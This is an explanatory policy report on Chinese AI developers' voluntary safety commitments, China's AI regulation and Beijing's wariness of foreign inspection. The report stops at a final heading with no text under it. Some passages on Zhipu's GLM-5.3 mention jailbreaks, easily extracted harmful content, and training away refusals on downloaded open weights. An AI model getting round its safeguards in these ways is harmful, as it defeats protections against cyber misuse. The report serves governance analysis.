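# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and Beijing's position on binding international rules

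## Who makes the promises, who makes the rules, and what outside oversight would mean

Chinese companies develop some of the most widely used AI models in the world, and since 2024 many of them have publicly promised to assess the risks of their models, guard against misuse and support research on the more extreme dangers. No court can punish a company for breaking these promises. The Chinese government regulates AI in detail at home and calls for global governance of AI through the United Nations, but it has been wary of arrangements that would let foreigners inspect Chinese developers. It is unclear whether the companies' commercial interests make the government more or less willing to accept such inspections, and the answer may well differ between companies and between ministries.

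### The developers

Eight developers matter most. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are large internet groups that built their businesses on online shopping, messaging, search and short video, and AI is one of several businesses for them. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are younger firms that do little besides AI. Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, uses the name Z.ai abroad. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Alibaba the Qwen family. Most of the eight release at least some models with open weights, meaning that they publish the trained parameters, and no regulator can recall the parameters after release.

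Chinese AI companies increasingly earn their income abroad. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects impressions from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. By Graylin's account, Chinese customers pay for video generation but hardly at all for text and general assistants, so foreign demand now drives growth. DeepSeek is an exception. It is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and its valuation rests on the expectation that the state will back it as a national champion. All this comes from conversations with unnamed people and includes no revenue figures, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size.

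### The state bodies

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, published after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, is a useful guide to the Chinese bureaucracy. Sheehan warns that parts of it are informed speculation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has led the drafting of the country's binding AI rules and enforces them. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. For most of the past five years its main concern was "content security", meaning that chatbots and recommendation feeds should not disrupt existing controls on online speech. In the last two years or so, the agency and the standards committee under it, TC260, have also taken up other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control.

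The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs the regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through a research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). In 2025 Yu Xiaohui was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). So when the alliance announces a promise by "industry", as it did for seventeen companies in December 2024, the announcement comes from a body led by a ministry's institute.

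CAICT also tests models. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do the work of an AI safety institute, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations by March 2024, including Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. The survey cites several experts who said companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because they can show good scores to customers. The tests are less useful to the public. In the first round of its safety benchmark, early in 2024, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models and published the scores without identifying which model earned which score.

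The Commerce Ministry handles export controls, which could come to cover AI models. The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy through its Department of Arms Control, whose head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has apparently coordinated AI policy across the ministries since 2023, though the government never announced the role and Sheehan could not establish how it works.

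In 2024 China set up an AI safety body in the hope of being invited to the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. The Biden administration was preparing the meeting, and foreign contacts had told the Chinese side that China would need its own institute even to be considered. Officials debated through the summer and autumn, while several bodies competed to run the new institute. Officials eventually settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Sheehan's contacts place under the NDRC. The association is not an inspector, and it is unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

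Sheehan also describes a mismatch that would complicate any inspection scheme. The people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power, while those in charge often lack both the experience and the inclination to deal with outsiders. The Cyberspace Administration sees models before their release but focuses mostly on domestic matters, and the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty have no part in testing models.

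### A promise, a law and an inspection

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little beyond its reputation. In China, such promises often take the form of self-discipline pacts, which companies sign under an official or semi-official body and which carry no legal penalties. The AIIA drafted one as early as 2019. The pact called for AI to "enhance well-being" and operate safely and controllably, and the companies agreed to help write standards to that end. A developer can also publish its own safety framework, which lists the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a limit.

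Some official guidance resembles law but is not legally binding. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) counts among Beijing's measures the government's AI safety governance framework 3.0, released in September 2026, which covers loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. But the first version, from 2024, was voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment analysis that Carr quotes, written in October 2025 about an earlier version, treats the framework as a way to advance safety without heavy-handed regulation. Carr's larger point, that China already has the filing and assessment American executives are now requesting, is better supported because it rests mainly on binding rules.

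Those rules began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023 and interim measures on generative AI that August. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (July 2023) already presented Beijing as a leader in AI regulation. Under the interim measures, a company must file any generative service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people with regulators. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, likens the procedure to licensing. The company must test its model on a bank of questions, the cyberspace regulators get access to the model before release to verify the result, and both the provincial and the national office must approve.

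By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had passed the required tests. By 31 October 2026 the number was 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). This is extensive binding regulation, but as Concordia AI described the tests, they covered content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Being on the list therefore doesn't show that anyone checked whether a model would help make a biological weapon.

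China still has no general AI law. The NDRC told reporters on 3 November 2026 that work on one would speed up, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). For now, regulators prefer to write narrow rules for one technology or use at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. By 2026 these rules covered AI agents and companion chatbots.

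External oversight means that a foreign government, an international body or an evaluator the Chinese state does not control checks Chinese developers. A rule between states can be binding without such oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, binds its members but has no inspectorate, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Governments can also make agreements that have neither legal force nor inspections, as Xi and Joe Biden did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

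Serious inspection of AI would be intrusive. Triolo, in the same collection as Graylin, writes that an evaluator needs to see the training infrastructure, saved copies of the model, data on its internal activity, and its architecture. Even within China, different institutions hold the technical skill and the legal power. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. There is little public evidence that it can legally demand unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and it also develops models itself. The Cyberspace Administration can demand them, but has looked mainly at content.

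The vocabulary is also ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and in official use it has often meant public order and control of information. Two officials can both call for "red lines" in AI safety and mean very different things. In CAICT's safety benchmark, the heading "bottom lines and red lines" covers politically sensitive and illegal content, while the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024 were autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.

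Beijing's baseline on international rules dates from 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks states to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI, and claims for every country an equal right to develop and use it. The ministry opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures", presumably with American chip controls in mind, and it wants AI available to the public on open-source terms. It also calls for testing according to levels of risk and for technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", but doesn't say who would do the reviewing. The ministry supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, and within days China's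 ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). However, the ministry wants decisions to rest on consensus and on "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and a body that works by consensus will struggle to inspect a member that objects. China has since added its own channel, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose founding agreement its legislature ratified on 6 November 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

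### What companies stand to gain or lose

Commercial interests could bear on this position in four ways, and they do not all push in the same direction.

A company that earns its money abroad may want a foreign or international body to vouch for it. Firms already use CAICT scores to win customers at home, but a bank in Frankfurt or a ministry in Jakarta would probably give more weight to a tester that Beijing does not control. This incentive is limited, since Chinese models sell abroad partly because they are cheap and open, and customers who run the weights on their own machines can test the models themselves instead of relying on a certificate.

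Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter and already find the rules burdensome. Several people argued that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety. That is plausible, but it also suits people who want Washington to lift its chip controls. Outside inspectors would also see trade secrets and might ask where a model was trained. Triolo notes that Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

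If Chinese AI companies are instruments of the state, their pledges are evidence about Beijing's diplomacy and reveal little about what the companies want. CAICT's role in the industry's promises and the state's stake in DeepSeek suggest that they are. That view fits less well with Graylin's report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups and that firms with plans abroad often resist, because state ownership can put off foreign customers and governments.

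*Limits that also bind American rivals.* Both the companies and the state might accept a restriction if it also bound OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their acceptance would depend largely on the kind of limit, since a fixed ceiling on capability would give Chinese developers time to catch up, while a rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the American lead. Chinese commentators tend to suspect that American proposals are of the second kind. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the party-run *Global Times*, cites experts who see American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an IAEA-style international standard for safety evaluation but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Sheehan, who favours talks, considers a bargain of the form "we do X because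 you've promised to do it too" unlikely for now and expects the important steps to be domestic. The two governments nevertheless held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

A single signature can fit several of these explanations. When Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, it could have been courting foreign customers or doing Chinese diplomacy a service, and quite possibly both. Four questions help to tell the explanations apart in each case:

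1. Who started it? If a company moved before any ministry or alliance asked, its own interest is the likelier cause. If CAICT drafted the text, the state's purposes were there from the beginning.
2. What did the company or the government promise? Outsiders can see when somebody misses a date or crosses a stated limit. They can hardly ever show that somebody failed to take "appropriate" measures.
3. Who can check? It may be the company alone, a Chinese institute, the Cyberspace Administration or an outsider, and only a check by an outsider whom the Chinese state does not control is external oversight.
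4. Which commercial interest was at stake? Foreign sales, trade secrets, chips and state investment tend to leave traces, such as a product launch or a share sale close to the date of the promise, although timing alone proves little.

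## Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments, 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The signatories included most of the large American developers and companies from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. The two governments initiated the commitments, and neither a Chinese ministry nor the AIIA played any visible part.

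The UK government highlighted Zhipu's participation in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), naming Zhipu and an Emirati institute before the full list of signatories. In a short statement for the release, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could transform many parts of life and brings with it "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", which Zhang said means aligning AI systems with human values and ethical standards. Zhang did not mention thresholds, a framework or a date.

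### What the signatories promised

The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company was to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. It would then develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

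The Seoul commitments leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and does its own assessments, and it has to consider independent evaluators' results only "as appropriate". It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the process, and it may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that they did not yet apply to it. Zhipu could still release open weights after signing, because the security commitment covers only unreleased weights.

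No outsider gained a right to inspect anything, but the framework had a due date, so anyone can check whether a company delivered it.

### The companies that stayed out, and two that came late

Other Chinese companies also had a chance to sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, after seeing how much the commitments would lose without them. Singer does not name the companies or say why they did not sign, but cautions that their absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest.

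Two of Singer's remarks about the AIIA commitments of December 2024 might also help to explain the absences in May. The Chinese text puts less weight on red lines, which Singer suggests could look too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show that it embraced AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years. Singer also notes that China often launches a domestic version of an international initiative before it moves closer to the original, because Chinese roots give an idea legitimacy in Chinese policy. The main businesses of Alibaba and Tencent depend on good relations with several ministries, so a safety promise made first to the British and South Korean governments may not have seemed worthwhile to them. The organisers also seem to have turned to Chinese companies fairly late, and a large company may have needed longer to clear the matter with officials.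 No public evidence shows which of these explanations is right.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that they were Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax makes models that handle text, images and sound, as well as chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. Both signed days before the frameworks were due.

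Alibaba and Tencent had invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, but neither signed the commitments in its own name. The companies that signed were young, with less to lose in China and more need to build a reputation abroad. That fits a commercial motive, though three companies are too few to support a strong conclusion.

### The missing frameworks

None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) published a safety policy on time, and there is no sign that any of them has done so since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by December 2025, none of them Chinese. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, places all three companies among the signatories that have not published one.

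Companies outside China also missed the deadline, including France's Mistral, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and the American firm Inflection AI. Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, had told the British government in Seoul that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France. Still, all three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, while twelve of the other seventeen published something. Lack of staff is a weak excuse, since Magic, a small company, met the deadline.

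Zhipu has given conflicting answers about whether it has published a safety framework. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked developers about the state of their frameworks, Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress". A year later, in its reply for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu said it had not published an official framework. The institute's researchers, who collected evidence until 3 June 2026, did not find one either. The earlier answer was probably a mistake. Whoever filled in the form may have been thinking of an internal document, or of the AIIA commitments, which Zhipu had also signed. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so other answers may be wrong too.

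Those answers give a mixed picture:

- *Safety staff.* In 2025 Zhipu treated the size and work of its safety team as confidential. In 2026 it reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).
- *Dangerous capabilities.* In 2025 Zhipu reported that it had trained its flagship model on harmful tasks, to see how dangerous it could become, in areas that included biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. But the institute's reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment in 2026 because they found little of substance to assess.
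- *Notification.* In both years Zhipu answered that a written policy obliges it to tell the regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. If that is right, Zhipu has such a threshold and has never published it.
- *Control of AGI.* Zhipu has a plan but keeps it internal. In 2025 the reason was that its models had not reached AGI. In 2026 it was that the field was changing fast and much remained uncertain.

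The reviewers gave Zhipu an overall grade of D-, which put it fifth of nine companies, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud. They thought it more transparent than its Chinese peers but attributed its rating mainly to Chinese regulation. One reviewer called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity".

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has personally gone much further than the Seoul commitments. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. No one in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. It is odd that he backed such a ban while his company has yet to publish a far more modest document, though the ban may have been easier to support because it required nothing of Zhipu that year.

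The foreign companies that did publish have also set a weaker example for Zhipu. The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines, in some cases because competitors might not do the same.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu came closest to acting as the Seoul commitments envisage when it presented its GLM-5.3 model but withheld the weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article for a German AI site, that Zhipu said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards before the weights were released. In the model card, the technical description that accompanies a release, Zhipu wrote under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" that these abilities had grown faster than expected, most of all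 in the later stages of an attack.

The figures on the card are Zhipu's own. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can understand and exploit a real flaw, up from 24.4 for the previous version. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly above the figures Zhipu gave for the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI. It still trailed those models at exploiting flaws.

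Zhipu released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August after what it described as two additional weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. The researcher took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

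That seems fair, since Zhipu assessed a model, disliked what it found and waited. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what result, if any, would have led it to withhold the weights permanently. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had argued a month earlier that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*), so a permanent refusal to publish was probably never likely.

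Open weights also undo part of the protection. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run on the host's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, and can also try to train away the refusals. Zhipu has told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, but it cannot do this to copies on other people's machines.

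The GLM-5.3 licence requires organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars to go through a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. This covers large cloud companies, which are also Zhipu's competitors, but not small criminal groups. A month after the release, Anthropic, also a competitor, reported that the model's safeguards were weak and that users could easily get harmful content out of it (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

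Zhipu has worked with outside organizations on cybersecurity, and all the named ones are Chinese. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), an article for the business outlet Yicai, describes a joint effort with Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin, Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory and others. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and began submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases. However, this work tested other people's software and does not replace an independent evaluation of the model.

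By this point Zhipu was advertising GLM-5.3 as level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on a widely used index of general ability. By that description, GLM-5.3 was frontier AI as defined in the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had signed, so the company could hardly argue that they did not cover its models.

### Foreign customers and the Entity List

Zhipu has not said what it expected to gain from signing, beyond Zhang's remarks about responsibility. But it sells mainly to organisations, and Singer describes it as third in China by market share among providers of language models to businesses. For such a company, appearing beside OpenAI and Google in a British government press release was a useful credential, and signing imposed no immediate burden.

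In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, saying the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu denies the military ties. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology covered by American export rules, and Washington normally refuses. The listing makes advanced chips harder for Zhipu to get and gives cautious customers a reason to avoid the company, though Americans can still buy from it.

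The Seoul signature evidently did not protect Zhipu from being listed. The American complaint concerned military use, which the commitments do not cover, so even a perfect safety framework would not have answered it. The listing can't fully explain why Zhipu published no framework, since MiniMax and 01.AI were not listed and did not publish one either. It may still have reduced Zhipu's interest, as the framework was due only weeks later.

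Zhipu remained open to foreign scrutiny. It was one of five companies, out of nine in the 2026 index, that answered the survey, and the only Chinese one; Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not reply. In September 2026 it announced a "no data retention" option for customers who use its models online, which China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) ranks among the strictest privacy arrangements of any major Chinese provider. Zhipu may have been quicker to offer this than a threshold on help with biological weapons because customers worry about where their data goes and can switch providers, while few are likely to ask for such a threshold.

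### The government's absence

The day after Zhipu's signature became public, ministers at the same summit agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China's government did not sign. In the copy that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published, the ministers affirm "the need for collaborative international approaches" and call it imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks. They also undertook to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, much the same task that the companies had accepted.

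China was also missing from the leaders' declaration of 21 May, but that means less because only ten countries and the European Union were party to it, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and nearly all of the ten were American allies. A much wider group, including India and Saudi Arabia, joined the ministerial statement. China had signed the declaration of the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, six months earlier, so it had no objection in principle to such texts. Its reasons for not signing in Seoul are not public. One plausible reading is that the Bletchley declaration expressed general concern, while the ministers in Seoul were starting to discuss limits, outside the United Nations framework that Beijing prefers.

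Zhipu's promise was easier for Beijing to accept than the ministerial statement, which would have committed the Chinese government itself to deciding with other governments what counts as a severe risk. Under the Seoul commitments, a company should define its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and share with them the details it cannot publish. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. According to its survey answers, Zhipu would notify only the regulator if a model crossed the threshold. It could therefore have kept all its promises without showing a foreign official anything unpublished.

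Beijing evidently tolerated the signature. Two well-known Chinese academics, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, then head of the Center for Long-term AI, welcomed the commitments in the British press release. It is unknown whether Zhipu first asked a ministry for permission. Tolerating a company's promise does not mean accepting foreign inspectors, and there is no sign that Zhipu ever pressed for them. A framework from Zhipu in February 2025 would have been a better test of Beijing's tolerance, because a Chinese company would have publicly stated which risks it considered intolerable, perhaps before any ministry did.

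## The safety commitments of seventeen Chinese companies, December 2024

Seven months after signing in Seoul, Zhipu joined sixteen other Chinese companies in making the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the AIIA commitments). CAICT drafted the text and published it through the AIIA in December 2024, so a signature is weaker evidence of what a company wanted than Zhipu's was in Seoul.

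### Who signed

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has an English text with the signatories under their registered names, some of which are hard to recognise. "Beijing Volcano Engine" is ByteDance's cloud business, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Beijing DeepQuest" is a literal rendering of DeepSeek's Chinese name. The seventeen were:

- *Internet groups:* Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent.
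- *Younger model developers:* DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
- *Older AI companies:* SenseTime and Megvii, known for image recognition, iFlytek (speech) and Fourth Paradigm (business software).
- *Equipment, security and telecoms:* Huawei, 360 Security Technology, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

Of the eight leading developers, only Moonshot did not sign. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin. Moonshot and StepFun, another model developer, had still not signed. Neither has visibly suffered for it, so signing was probably encouraged rather than compulsory.

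### The six promises

Each company undertakes to name a person responsible for AI safety and to set up a specialised team that assesses risks. It will define "realistic" baselines for risk, manage risk from development through to deployment, and write down how it identifies and deals with problems. These commitments may be hard to carry out. According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, which struggles to coordinate research, IT and legal staff across the group.

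The second promise is to red-team models before releasing or updating them, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before others do. For large models, the companies will give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Chinese companies hope to sell AI in those sectors, and buyers such as hospitals would want such tests. But the companies do not promise to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

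The promises on data and infrastructure are the most concrete. The companies will watch for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data, and will encrypt business data and restrict access to it. They will also run regular penetration tests on the systems that host their models and set up an incident procedure that makes clear who is accountable. Most of this is ordinary information security, which large cloud providers already need to keep their customers.

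On transparency, the companies promise to disclose their safety measures and describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They may do so in model documentation or service agreements. They do not promise to publish test results.

Last, the companies promise to research frontier safety, covering bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in robots. This is the closest they come to the dangers that dominated the discussion in Seoul, and they promise only to study them and share their findings.

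The first promise includes one clause on open source, which commits companies to adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". CAICT's inclusion of this clause is notable because most of the leading signatories publish weights and the Seoul commitments have no equivalent. However, a company that publishes a model with a short list of risks could plausibly claim to have kept this promise. CAICT followed with a separate Open-Source Safety Initiative in July 2025. Its partners were the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution, Ant Group and others, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). The initiative has four principles, including establishing safety standards and encouraging responsible use.

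### The missing thresholds

Singer found that the two sets of commitments sometimes use identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

| | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | CAICT, through the AIIA | British and South Korean governments |
| Deadline | None | Published framework by February 2025 |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines, set by each company | Thresholds for intolerable risk, set and explained by each company |
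| Consequence of exceeding them | None stated | No further development or deployment if safeguards fail |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update, with a focus on reliability | Assessment of severe risks, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises | Mainly protection of unreleased weights |
| Open models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate promise |

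The main difference is that no signatory of the Chinese text has to say at what point it would stop. A baseline could in principle work as a threshold if a company published it and tied a decision to it, but companies don't have to do either. The Future of Life Institute's latest comparison of safety frameworks places the sentence about baselines next to the Seoul text on thresholds. For the next step, turning a tolerance for risk into something measurable, its entry for the Chinese companies is "Not Applicable".

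Some of the evidence supports Singer's suggestion that red lines would have looked like overregulation while Beijing was pursuing growth. The opening paragraph of the commitments presents safety as a way to support "high-quality development" and seize a new round of opportunities. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China put more weight on AI as a source of economic growth after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The commitments still had no thresholds when CAICT revised the text that July, as would be expected if growth was the reason for leaving them out.

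However, in July 2024, five months before the companies signed, the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI "safety supervision system", so Beijing was signalling control as well as enthusiasm. It already required companies to submit chatbots for testing before release, which is much more restrictive than a threshold that a company sets for itself.

Chinese institutions also discussed red lines openly. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and other dangers. That month StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists calling for verifiable red lines, although StepFun had not signed the much milder AIIA commitments. Even CAICT, in its January 2026 report, advised developers to define how much frontier risk they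 will accept and cited OpenAI's practice of not deploying models above a certain risk level.

Fear of overregulation probably explains only part of why the commitments contain no red lines. CAICT seems comfortable with red lines in research or advice but avoided them where they would oblige a company to stop. The mix of signatories may matter as much. A threshold for help with biological weapons has little meaning for Megvii or China Mobile, and CAICT wanted a text that all seventeen could sign. CAICT also considers the probability of AI being used for chemical or biological weapons hard to calculate, which may have played a part. But foreign developers faced the same difficulty, and twelve of the Seoul signatories published policies anyway. Singer offers the growth explanation only as a possibility, and no published draft or official statement settles the question.

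### What followed in July 2025

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, and in July it and the AIIA put them on a website. Eighteen companies took part. By then there were 22 signatories, so at least four did not contribute. CAICT gives the number that took part in its January 2026 report but does not name them.

The website's 43 entries are arranged under the six promises and cover safety teams, risk management, baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI describes them as brief, still fairly generic summaries of common practices that reveal little about what any single company does. That is a poor result for the promise on transparency, since a customer can't find out how Alibaba's baselines differ from Tencent's. Still, the website followed within eight months, and by then none of the Chinese signatories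 of the Seoul commitments had published even a generic account.

CAICT also presented a new document, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats it as a "second round" of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A published reply counters that the document is only the alliance's plan for further work, so companies could not have signed it yet.

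CAICT's announcement, which the Chinese security site Secrss (2025) reposted with the full text, shows that both accounts are partly wrong. The members of the China AI Safety and Development Association launched the framework, and CAICT presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government-linked institute. No list of companies follows the text. AI Frontiers is therefore right that DeepSeek did not sign, but as far as the announcement shows, neither did Alibaba, Tencent or anyone else, so the missing signature is not evidence that DeepSeek was backing away.

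The reply is wrong to treat the document as a work plan, which would have tasks and dates. The text has seven promises in the first person, under which "we" adopt the commitments as a code of conduct. The only thing resembling a plan is one sentence in the announcement, where CAICT promises to work with the "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing. CAICT presumably meant the companies that had signed the earlier text, and its January 2026 report counts the 22 signatures under that text alone.

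The framework is best understood as a revised version that CAICT and its partner institutes adopted on behalf of industry. The first five promises are nearly the same as before, so the old signatures cover them. Under the sixth, which is partly new, companies should assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and prevent abuse in high-risk settings. The seventh is entirely new and concerns international cooperation, mainly taking part in dialogues and sharing experience of managing risks. The sixth and seventh are closest to foreign concerns, but no company has visibly signed either.

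The revision also dropped the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and it no longer mentions agents. Misuse has therefore replaced loss of control as the main frontier concern, though it is unclear why. On the same occasion, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the framework does not specify which risks count as frontier risks.

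Outsiders now often treat the new text as if the companies had signed it. The Future of Life Institute lists it as a commitment that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud "signed on to", and so credits them with two promises they may never have made.

### Whether anyone checked

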